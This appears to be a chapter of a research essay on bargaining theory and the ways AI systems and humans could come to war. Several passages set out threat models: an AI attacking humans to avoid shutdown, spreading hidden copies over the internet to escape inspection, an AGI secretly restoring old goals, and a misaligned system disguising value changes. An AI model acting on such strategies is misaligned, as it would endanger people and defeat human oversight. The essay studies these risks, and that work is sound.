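| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1000 when they could have had 3000. Salib and Goldstein say only the relationship between the payoffs matters, not the exact figures, and accept that other assumptions would produce a different game.

Threatening to punish an AI system for attacking would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted or retrained might help. In one example, humans still make the AI work for them, but the right raises its payoff from 0 to 1500, more than the 1000 it would get by attacking, and humans keep 3500.

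This arrangement is fragile. If attacking a passive opponent is worth 3999 instead of 5000, humans would have to give up more than 1000 to satisfy the AI, which would leave them with less than the 3000 they could get by ignoring it. But the AI would attack if they ignored it. Humans would also find it hard to make a credible promise to always honour such a right, since humans lose whatever the AI gains from it.

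A contract that simply banned attacks would also fail, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to be able to own property, make ordinary contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. For example, humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer cure. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and each deal leaves both sides better off. Salib and Goldstein argue that billions of such deals would eventually be worth more to each side than destroying the other.

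In their first game, a side gets 5000 by attacking a passive opponent and 3000 by leaving it alone. Suppose peace also brought each side trade worth 2500 (an illustrative figure, not theirs). Each side would then get 5500 from peace, so peace would be an equilibrium. But mutual attack would still be one too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Trade therefore gives a side a reason to keep the peace only if it trusts the other side to do so.

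The proposal also depends on courts that keep working and governments that don't repeal the new rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that law coordinates the expectations of millions of people, and that changing it is slow and difficult. That argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker over a longer period, when AI systems might need much less from humans.

### Programs that read each other

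Software might make a promise credible even if two sides meet only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to do this in 2004. Suppose A and B play the arming game once, and each submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting. A submits a program that disarms if the other program's code is identical to its own and arms otherwise. If B submits the same program, both disarm and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program arms, and B gets at most 1. So neither side can gain by switching to another program. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

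The promise has to be conditional. If A bound itself to disarm whatever B did, B would arm and get 4, leaving A with 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile. If B's program has one extra space, both programs arm. Programs written by different companies would almost never match.

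A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will disarm when facing this one. It disarms if it finds a proof and otherwise arms. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

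It is less obvious what two copies of this program would do, since each disarms only if it can first prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that both disarm if the maximum proof length is large enough. Their proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies disarm. The system can prove that if a short enough proof of this statement exists, both copies will find it and disarm, which makes the statement true. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the system can then prove that both copies disarm, so they find that proof and disarm.

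Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that simulates its opponent instead of proving things about it. With a small probability, say 1 percent, the program disarms unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent does when facing it and makes the same choice. The 1 percent chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. After about 100 levels on average, a simulated program disarms unconditionally, and every program above it copies that choice. An opponent that always arms would get 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 on average, far less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

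In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a general theorem about conditional commitments. It applies when both sides know all the relevant facts, can make such commitments and can act on a shared random signal. As Clifton and colleagues describe it, any efficient outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone can then be an equilibrium. In the example where A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, the theorem covers every division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. To give A 0.6, for example, each side commits to accept that division if the other has made the same commitment, and to fight otherwise.

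Conditional commitments could prevent several of the wars in the previous section. If each side could gain from a surprise attack, each could bind itself not to attack as long as the other was bound too. If A is growing stronger, it could make its promise about next year's prize binding. But the theorem doesn't determine which division the two sides will choose, and they might still clash over that.

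In practice, an AI system may learn only part of what is in another system's code. For example, one company might be able to question another's system but not look inside it. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma in which programs had incomplete information about each other. The more the programs could learn, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium. Cooperation also became more common in a simulated population where successful programs spread. Researchers have also begun to test language models in games of this kind, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

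Humans can't easily take part in such an arrangement. Duclaux and colleagues say company bylaws and constitutions could serve as programs, but people have to carry out a constitution, and they may decide not to. So even if humans could read an AI system well enough to check its promise, the system might have no similar way of checking theirs.

### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

A side that can prove its strength may have to do so. Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, each equally likely, and A will give B a share equal to A's estimate of that chance. If B offers no proof, A assumes the average of 50 percent, so B does better to prove its chance if it is 80 percent. The average for a silent B is then 40 percent, so B will also offer proof if its chance is 60 percent. That lowers the average to 30 percent, so B will offer proof at 40 percent as well.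 A can then infer that a silent B has only a 20 percent chance. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling can stop early if proof is costly. If proving its strength costs B 0.12, a B with a 40 percent chance would give up 0.12 to raise its share by only 0.1, so it stays silent, and A can't distinguish it from the weakest B. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that when disclosure is costly and an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists, full unravelling fails a standard test of whether an equilibrium is plausible. Unravelling can also fail if A isn't sure that B can prove its strength, because B's silence then reveals less.

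B has little reason to reveal its position if A will use the information to demand more. In the earlier example, A had an even chance of winning and demanded 0.65, while B's cost of war was between 0 and 0.4. If B's cost was 0.3, it would accept and keep 0.35. If B had first proved that cost, A would have demanded 0.8 and left it with 0.2.

If B's cost is 0.05, it rejects the demand and gets 0.45 on average by fighting. B could avoid the war by proving its cost, but A would then demand 0.55, leaving B with the same 0.45. Because A would keep everything saved by not fighting, B would stay silent if disclosure carried even a tiny cost or risk. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this and finds that, in some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence leaves a party worse off than having none.

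DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case where inspecting one side's army would also reveal that side's weak point. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong, and B has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.2 if A attacked the right place, but A would lose 0.15 if it attacked the wrong one. A won't guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. But inspectors assessing B's army would also find the weak point.

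A strong B expects 0.5 from war. If it let the inspectors in, A might offer it 0.5 and then attack the weak point, leaving it with 0.3. So B keeps the inspectors out, and the risk of a low offer and a war remains.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. B binds itself to reveal everything if A has bound itself to offer the agreed terms and leave the weak point alone, and to reveal nothing otherwise. They prove that two sides that can bind themselves this way can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided each does at least as well as it could expect to without an agreement, given what it privately knows.

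They also design a program that applies this idea by simulating its opponents. Like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, so an opponent can exploit it slightly. If the largest possible payoff is 1 and the program has a 1 percent chance of cooperating unconditionally, an opponent can gain at most about 0.02 by cheating.

A system that shows its code might give away its secrets before it has received any promise in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI system could place a copy of itself in a secure box, a computing environment from which the copies can't act on the outside world. There the copies would read each other's full code and report back only what their commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Human negotiators can't do the same, because nobody can make them forget a rival's war plans.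 However, both AI systems would have to trust the hardware, which one of them might have built.

### Changing goals or building a successor

An AI system might also make a promise credible by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AGI that offers someone called Alice a reward for treating it well. Suppose good treatment gives the AGI 5 units of utility and handing over the reward takes away 2. Once Alice has treated it well, the AGI ends up with 5 if it keeps the reward and 3 if it hands it over. Alice foresees this and doesn't treat it well, so the AGI gets nothing. But if the AGI first changes its goals so that breaking a promise takes away 4, keeping the reward leaves it with only 1. Alice can then trust the offer, and the AGI gets 3.

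This works only if Alice can see that the AGI's goals have really changed. She also has to worry about a hidden mechanism that will restore the old goals once the AGI no longer needs her. Miller and colleagues point out that the AGI might not know about such a mechanism, because an earlier version could have installed it and created false memories. They add that the ability to change goals makes a good reputation less reassuring, since an AGI that has always kept its word might stop caring about its reputation.

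Two AI systems could instead build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton and colleagues call this a value handshake. In the example where war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, a new system that spent 60 percent of the resources on A's goals and 40 percent on B's would give them 0.6 and 0.4, so both would do better than by fighting. Once A and B had handed over all their resources to it, neither would have the means to break the treaty.

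The treaty would need to specify how the successor divides resources, because merging the two sets of goals would not guarantee each side a share. Suppose each unit of resources can produce one unit of what A wants or one unit of what B wants. A successor that gave A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and maximised the weighted total, would spend everything on A's goals. B would get nothing, so it would rather fight than accept the treaty.

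The handover could provoke an attack. Suppose A has 6 units of military strength and B has 4, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and the successor can't intervene until both sides have handed over everything. If A hands over 3 units first, B's chance of winning rises from 40 to 57 percent. After subtracting 0.1 for losses from fighting, war is worth 0.47 to B, more than the 0.4 B would get from the successor, so B attacks. If A hands over only 1 unit, B's chance rises to 44 percent, war is worth 0.34, and B has no reason to attack. The two sides could therefore take turns handing over small amounts.

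Each side also has to be sure that the successor will carry out the treaty. Salib and Goldstein write that no one today knows how to reliably ensure that AI systems pursue the goals humans want. AI systems that built a successor could face the same problem, and one of them might secretly build in a bias. If humans joined the treaty, they would have to give up power to a system they might be unable to check.

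### Accepting the result of a simulated war

Another proposal is for two AI systems to simulate a war, or fight over just 1 percent of the disputed territory, and bind themselves in advance to accept the result for the whole territory. Like the lotteries discussed earlier, this would ideally give each side the same chance of winning as a full war while avoiding most of the destruction.

One reply is that if the two sides know too little about each other to reach a bargain, they may also know too little to agree to the simulation. The example in which A demands 0.65 shows how this could happen. A has an even chance of winning, so a binding simulated war is worth 0.5 to A, while making the demand and risking a real war is worth about 0.556. A would therefore refuse the simulation, even though both sides know the odds. It hopes B will give way to avoid the costs of a real war, which a simulated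 war doesn't have.

A simulation would also need accurate information about both sides' weapons and plans, which a side with a secret weapon may not want to provide. The sides would need a safe way to disclose this information and a way to bind the loser to the result. If they had both, they could probably agree on a division without a simulation.

### What could prevent these devices from working

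Most of these devices require proof that the code an AI system shows is the code that controls its actions. Otherwise, the system could show a peaceful program while another program controls its weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this obstacle and say that today's AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency and commitment ability that their theorem assumes.

Even genuine code might also be impossible to interpret. A large neural network's promises may not have a specific location among its billions of weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together to make this possible. A program that searches for proof that its opponent will keep the peace might find none for such a network, and it would then treat a peaceful opponent as hostile.

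Copies of the same model have an advantage because they can compare their weights without understanding how the weights work. They would also have to compare their instructions and memories, since copies with the same weights can behave differently.

Even if one copy of an AI system can prove that it will keep a promise, the promise may not bind other copies. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI system that expected humans to shut it down might spread copies of itself over the internet. One copy could then sign a treaty and hand its resources to a successor while another stayed hidden. Inspectors could check every known data centre and still not be sure they had found every copy. A hidden copy would matter less if it had little computing power, and large amounts of computing power are harder to hide than a file.

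Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why these devices might not be ready when AI systems need them. Making a system easier for rivals to read could take time and resources away from making it stronger. Suppose A did this work alone and its chance of winning fell from 60 to 40 percent. The value of war to A would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, so B could offer it much worse terms. Each side may therefore wait for the other to go first. They could solve this by promising to do the work at the same time, but they don't yet have a way to make that promise credible.

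AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or examine each other's workings. In the meantime, they may not be much better than humans at binding themselves to agreements.

Even extremely advanced AI systems could face some limits. Clifton and colleagues imagine civilisations of AI systems whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that nobody could summarise it. The only way to find out might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what they would do in different situations. It might also be hard to verify that the private information a civilisation disclosed was real.

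### How partial progress could make conflict worse

Clifton and colleagues warn that a small improvement in credibility could make conflict worse by encouraging AI systems to commit to more threats. Suppose A can bind itself to damage B unless B hands over 0.2. If A carries out the threat, B loses 0.5 and A loses 0.1. Let q be the chance that B recognises that A is bound. B hands over the 0.2 if it recognises this; otherwise it refuses, and A carries out the threat.

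On average, A gains 0.2q − 0.1(1 − q) by making the threat, so it does so only if q is more than one-third:

| Chance that B recognises the commitment | Does A make the threat? | Average damage to A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.18 |
| 100% | Yes | 0 |

Raising q from 20 to 40 percent causes damage where there was none. Raising it further reduces the damage, which disappears at 100 percent, but B then has to hand over 0.2 every time.

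Tools for inspecting AI systems could also make conflict more likely if they arrived before tools for binding those systems to agreements. In the example with the weak point, A didn't attack because it didn't know where to aim. If A could read B's code but still couldn't bind itself not to exploit what it found, it could find the weak point and attack it.

Commitments to incompatible demands can also clash, and making them more credible only makes it harder for either side to back down.

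## War from incompatible demands

A bargaining range contains many deals, and the two sides rank them in opposite orders. If the range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7, as in the earlier example, A wants 0.7 and B wants A to have 0.5. Each may commit to accepting only the deal it likes best. If both do, they can end up at war even though neither is hiding anything and both would have kept any agreement they reached.

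### A game of two demands

Suppose A and B each make one demand at the same time and can't change it afterwards. A hard demand is for 0.6 of the prize, and a soft one is for 0.4. Two soft demands leave 0.2 unclaimed, which the sides split, so each gets 0.5. If one side makes a hard demand and the other a soft one, each gets what it demanded. Two hard demands add up to 1.2, more than the whole prize, and lead to a war worth 0.1 to each side.

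| | B is soft | B is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A is soft | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A is hard | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 |

A being hard and B soft is a peaceful equilibrium, and so is the reverse. But each side prefers a different one, and neither has particular reason to expect its rival to give way.

In another equilibrium, each side independently makes a hard demand with the same probability q and a soft demand otherwise. The average payoff is then 0.6(1 − q) + 0.1q for a hard demand and 0.5(1 − q) + 0.4q for a soft one. These are equal when q is 0.25, so each side makes a hard demand 25 percent of the time. War follows when both do, which happens 6.25 percent of the time.

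If war were worth 0 to each side, each would make a hard demand 20 percent of the time, and both would do so, leading to war, 4 percent of the time. If war were worth −0.5 to each side, the chance of war would fall to 1 percent. Higher costs make this kind of war rarer but do not eliminate it, because a side that fears war more is more likely to make a soft demand, which makes a hard demand safer for its rival.

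This assumes that the size of the hard demand stays the same. If the hard demand is h, the soft one is 1 − h, and war is worth w to each side, then

q = (h − 0.5)/(0.5 − w).

With a hard demand of 0.8, a soft demand of 0.2 and a war worth 0.1, each side makes the hard demand 75 percent of the time, and war follows 56 percent of the time. Larger demands are more dangerous partly because a side gains less by giving way instead of fighting. If the hard demand is 0.9, giving way is worth only 0.1, the same as war, so neither side has a reason to make the soft demand. A side that can choose the size of its demand may ask for as much as its rival will tolerate, and the rival will tolerate more when war is worse.

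### Giving up the freedom to retreat

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a bargainer can win concessions through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". If A binds itself to demand 0.6 and B learns of this before choosing, B must choose between 0.4 and a war worth 0.1, so it accepts 0.4. A then gets 0.6 for certain, rather than the average of 0.475 it gets when both sides choose at random.

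Schelling's example was two people haggling over a house. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. But if they bargain by post, each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models this idea. Each side holds part of a territory and can challenge the other by irrevocably ordering its army to occupy more. If only one side challenges, the other can concede or fight. If both challenge, there is a war. Each side knows only its own cost of challenging, which can be negative if, for example, a confrontation pleases voters at home. A lone challenger claims exactly as much as its rival will concede, so war happens only when both sides challenge.

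Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the two sides are alike, making war costlier can at first make it more likely. The table shows a simplified version in which each side holds half the territory, would win a war half the time, and gains nothing by moving first. Each side's cost of challenging is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 1.

| Cost of war to each side | Share a lone challenger ends up with | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war |
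|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 44% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 42% | 17% |

Until the cost of war reaches 0.5, raising it makes each side willing to concede more, which makes a challenge more tempting. Above 0.5, a lone challenger can already take everything, so extra cost only discourages challenges. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev assisted the Cuban revolution in 1960, he was apparently convinced that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

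Sometimes neither side backs down. In 1958 and 1959, China and India began moving troops into remote border regions that both claimed. Neither government wanted a war, but their leaders were under political pressure at home, and Baliga and Sjöström argue that neither could retreat once it had committed itself. The two countries went to war in October 1962.

Better ways of making commitments could increase the danger of war. Baliga and Sjöström describe a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in which commitments are easy to attempt but sometimes fail. Both sides always try to commit to the largest possible demand. A side facing such a demand gets no more by conceding than by fighting, so it loses almost nothing by trying to commit to the same demand, and it gains a great deal if its rival's attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the other,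 war follows 81 percent of the time.

The risk of war can be much lower in Baliga and Sjöström's model, even though commitments there never fail, because some sides find the burden of making a challenge too great. An AI system that could commit itself just by editing its code might face very little burden, which would make its situation more like the one Ellingsen and Miettinen describe.

### Commitment races

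In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that AI systems will make commitments too early. An agent that judges actions only by their expected consequences will usually give in to a threat it believes, and will make threats it expects to work. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. Committing earlier in time is not enough, because a commitment has no influence on a rival that hasn't learned of it.

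One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and wait. Suppose A can either make a binding commitment now to demand 0.6, or wait and find out what B has done. Let r be the chance that B has already committed to demanding 0.6 for itself without A's knowledge. Committing gets A 0.1 if B has also committed and 0.6 if B has not, because B will then give way. Waiting gets A 0.4 if B has committed and 0.5 if B is also waiting.

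A does better by committing if r is less than 25 percent, so foresight gives A a reason to wait only if A thinks B may well have committed already. If A believes B is careful, A has more reason to commit, because a careful B is probably still waiting. If A expects B to use any delay to commit first, waiting is worth only 0.4, and A should commit if r is below 40 percent.

A could instead demand 0.6 but promise to back down if B turned out to have made the same demand. However, DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that B could exploit this promise by making a high demand, so A may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

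The chance of meeting a stubborn opponent is a better reason to avoid hard demands. Suppose some agents would rather fight than accept less than half. A hard demand against one of them leads to a war worth 0.1 instead of an even split worth 0.5, a loss of 0.4. Against an agent that gives way, a hard demand gains 0.1 over an even split. So hard demands are better on average only if fewer than 20 percent of opponents are stubborn. AI systems known to refuse unfair demands might therefore receive few of them.

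AI systems that punish unfair demands may still fight if they disagree about what is unfair. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully to be punished.

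For example, suppose A and B must divide 100 units of computing power, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50 units. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 units.

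Clifton and colleagues mention a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents whose standards of fairness differ. An agent that receives a demand it considers unfair accepts it just rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by making it. In the demand game, an agent that wants an even split could accept a demand for 0.6 with a probability of 78 percent. The other side would then get 0.78 × 0.6 + 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.49 on average, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. The chance of war would still be 22 percent, compared with 100 percent if the agent always refused.

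Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that humans can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He adds that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against or may care less about their reputation than humans do. He is not certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

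A more recent essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes the race in more detail. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them. Until each knows which program the other has committed to, each agent can partially commit, spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit, and open or close the channel through which it learns about the other's commitments. Once both agents know, the programs exchange demands and announce what they will do if the demands clash.

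Alice might protect herself by closing the channel through which she learns of Bob's commitments. If Bob knows that his commitments can't influence her, he has less reason to make an extreme demand. But Bob might close his channel for the same reason, and then each would make commitments without knowing the other's.

The model leaves out private information and unreliable promises, so neither can be the reason that bargaining fails. It also does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or judge each other correctly. In the demand game, the 6.25 percent chance of war depends on each side knowing that its rival makes a hard demand 25 percent of the time, and a small error shared by both sides can change the outcome. If both put that chance at 20 percent, a hard demand looks slightly better, so both make one and war is certain. If both put it at 30 percent, they make soft demands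 and there is no war.

### Focal points

Two sides may avoid a clash if one deal stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. If several people win a prize only by all naming the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. In the demand game, an even split could be a focal point. But two AI systems might disagree about what an even split is, since they could divide computing power equally between the systems or in proportion to the number of copies of each.

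Goldstein uses focal points to explain how wars stay limited. In his example, each side chooses between limited war and total war, in which it tries to incapacitate the other completely:

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

This kind of game is called a stag hunt. Unlike in the demand game, both sides get their best outcome when both hold back. But each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Promises may not help much, because each side is better off if the other holds back, whatever it plans to do itself. A side that intends total war would therefore promise restraint too.

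Schelling thought that human enemies rely on conspicuous stopping places, such as rivers, shorelines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's home territory. Such limits are easier to keep when both sides have something similar to lose, so that each can answer an attack in kind.

Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would lack many of the boundaries that help human enemies limit a war. Any general-purpose AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians to spare in return for sparing human ones. AI systems may have no cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

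Goldstein suggests ways to fill some of these gaps by design. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, or governments could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Humans could also adapt a 1955 idea of the physicist Leo Szilard and publish a "price list" that names, for each human city, the computer cluster they would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. AI systems trained on human writing would know where human armies have usually stopped, but they might doubt that humans would show them the same restraint.

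Goldstein's argument is more about how far a war would spread than about whether one would start. If both sides expected any war to become total, they might be more reluctant to begin one. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, that fear could also tempt each side to challenge the other.

### Fallbacks for when demands clash

Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI systems could make conditional commitments in layers. If their first demands clashed, both sides would be committed to trying a second round of bargaining, then a third if that failed, and so on.

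A fallback like this can leave both sides worse off. Suppose that in the demand game a second round replaces war with a settlement worth 0.35 to each side. If both sides are still hard 25 percent of the time, each gets about 0.49 on average, up from 0.475. But a clash now does less harm, which gives each side a reason to be hard more often. In the new random equilibrium, each is hard 67 percent of the time, their demands clash 44 percent of the time, and each gets about 0.43 on average, less than the 0.475 it got without the fallback.

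A safe Pareto improvement is meant to avoid this. It changes how the sides bargain without leaving any of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. The basic idea is to make a clash less destructive while the sides keep bargaining as though it were as destructive as before.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates this with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a commission. If both commissions send an army to claim the desert, the result is a devastating war. A commission could instead send only its country's leader to claim it, but neither will, because the other country's army could then invade.

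The two parliaments can agree to bar both commissions from raising an army, and to reward them as if conflicting unarmed claims were as bad as a war. Each commission then has the same incentives as before, so it should be just as likely to claim the desert, but if both claim it, there is no war.

The parliaments don't have to agree on a fair division or predict how often the commissions will clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer need only two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that if one of a commission's options is worse than another whatever its rival does, removing the worse option won't change what the commission chooses. The second is that the commissions will play two games with the same structure in the same way.

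Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how payments can help. Their example is based on Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The drivers agree in advance to announce their choices instead of acting on them, and to replace each result with a better one:

| Choices | Original result | Result under the agreement |
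|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new number is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare exactly as before. The extra value comes from an option that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it alone, but under the agreement the first driver shares the 8. When both drivers announce that they will dare, they still have to crash about 42 percent of the time. If they never crashed, daring would be safer than in the original game, and they might dare more often.

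An AI system could also protect itself from threats by adopting a surrogate goal. In the earlier example, A threatens to damage B unless B hands over 0.2, and A would lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat. B could build a successor that also dislikes something harmless, such as computer simulations of clouds, as much as it dislikes that damage. If A loses slightly less than 0.1 by simulating clouds, it will threaten to do that instead. The successor gives in just as often as B would have, so A is no worse off. But if the threat fails, A simulates some clouds and destroys nothing that B originally cared about.

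### Whether each side would agree to a fallback

A fallback agreement that would benefit both A and B may still fail if B expects A to take advantage of it by demanding more. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. To get B to agree, A has to show that its demands would have been the same if B had refused, and researchers haven't settled exactly what A would need to prove.

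The timing of a surrogate goal also matters. If B adopts one before deciding what to demand, its successor makes that decision and has a real stake in avoiding the new threats. If B makes the decision itself, knowing that threats can no longer hurt it, it may demand too much. The two sides may also prefer different fallbacks, which would give them another bargaining problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines how far such agreements can reduce these losses when each side maximises its own expected utility. According to DiGiovanni, the paper identifies conditions under which each side prefers to take part, and under which neither does worse than if it had given in completely. In the demand game, two hard demands would then leave each side with at least 0.4.

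This protects both sides only if the fallback doesn't change their demands. If a clash were worth 0.4 to each side, a hard demand would never be worse than a soft one. Both sides might then always make hard demands and get 0.4 each, less than the 0.475 they averaged when a clash meant war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the two sides commit independently and can check precisely how each would have responded to other commitments.

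Some versions need less inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that each side can check afterwards by watching what the other does, such as a promise not to take certain actions. Human governments could make such promises too, but finding out that a rival has broken one is little help if the rival has already won.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might rule these out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult humans. Developers would have to word it carefully, because a misaligned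 system could try to pass off another change to its values as a surrogate goal.

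## Goals and incentives that make war seem cheap

The bargaining range exists only if the people or systems that choose war lose something from it. They may lose very little because others do the fighting, or because they can easily replace what the war destroys. They may also like taking risks, or welcome the harm to their opponent.

### Leaders who keep the gains and share out the losses

In the earlier example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, war costs each side 0.1, and the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If leaders on both sides feel only a tenth of those costs, the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal is still possible, but leaders who misjudge the odds by a few percentage points could easily miss it.

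If a leader takes a larger share of what the country wins than of what it loses, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli call the ratio of these two shares political bias. A leader who owns 2 percent of the country's wealth but would keep 6 percent of anything it captured has a bias of 3.

In one of their examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war would destroy 10 of each country's wealth, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. On average, each country would lose 10 by fighting. But a leader with a bias of 3 counts the expected gain of 20 (half of 40) as 60. The expected losses are 30 (the 10 destroyed plus half of 40), so this leader expects to gain 30 from war.

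The other country can still buy peace if its leader is unbiased. That leader will pay up to 10 to avoid the war, and a payment of 10 also counts as 30 to the biased leader. With a bias of 4, however, the biased leader sees war as a profit of 50 and would want a payment of 12.5, which is more than the other side will give. If both leaders have a bias of 3, neither will pay, and the countries fight.

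Bias can also be less than 1, for instance if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat. In this model, two unbiased leaders never fight as long as they can pay each other and the one who takes the money can commit to peace. Jackson and Morelli offer this as a reason democracies rarely fight each other, though they assume, without testing it, that democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

There is some direct evidence that what politicians personally stand to lose affects their decisions about war. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared members of the US Congress with draft-age sons to those with draft-age daughters during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. Having a draft-age son reduced votes in favour of conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points, and support recovered once the son was too old to serve. Since chance largely decides whether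 a child is a boy or a girl, this is fairly strong evidence. But it concerns votes on conscription, and a legislator could oppose the draft while supporting the war.

### Sending AI systems to fight

A government that fought with AI systems instead of soldiers would put fewer of its citizens' children at risk, and perhaps none of its leaders' children. If the pattern in Congress carries over, this would make leaders more willing to fight, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The enemy might also respond by attacking cities or power stations, which would again harm people at home.

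An AI system that decides for its owner whether to go to war might have no stake in the outcome. Its bias would then depend on what its developers rewarded. If they rewarded it for capturing territory and ignored the money and lives lost, it would act like a leader with an enormous bias toward war. If they replaced any system that lost a war, it might be more cautious than its owner wanted.

Some owners might want a biased system. In the example above, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 receives 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting, so even peace-loving citizens gain by choosing a biased leader. But if their neighbour chooses one too, there will be a war. Jackson and Morelli show that when countries choose their leaders, there is always an equilibrium without war in which at least one country has a biased leader.

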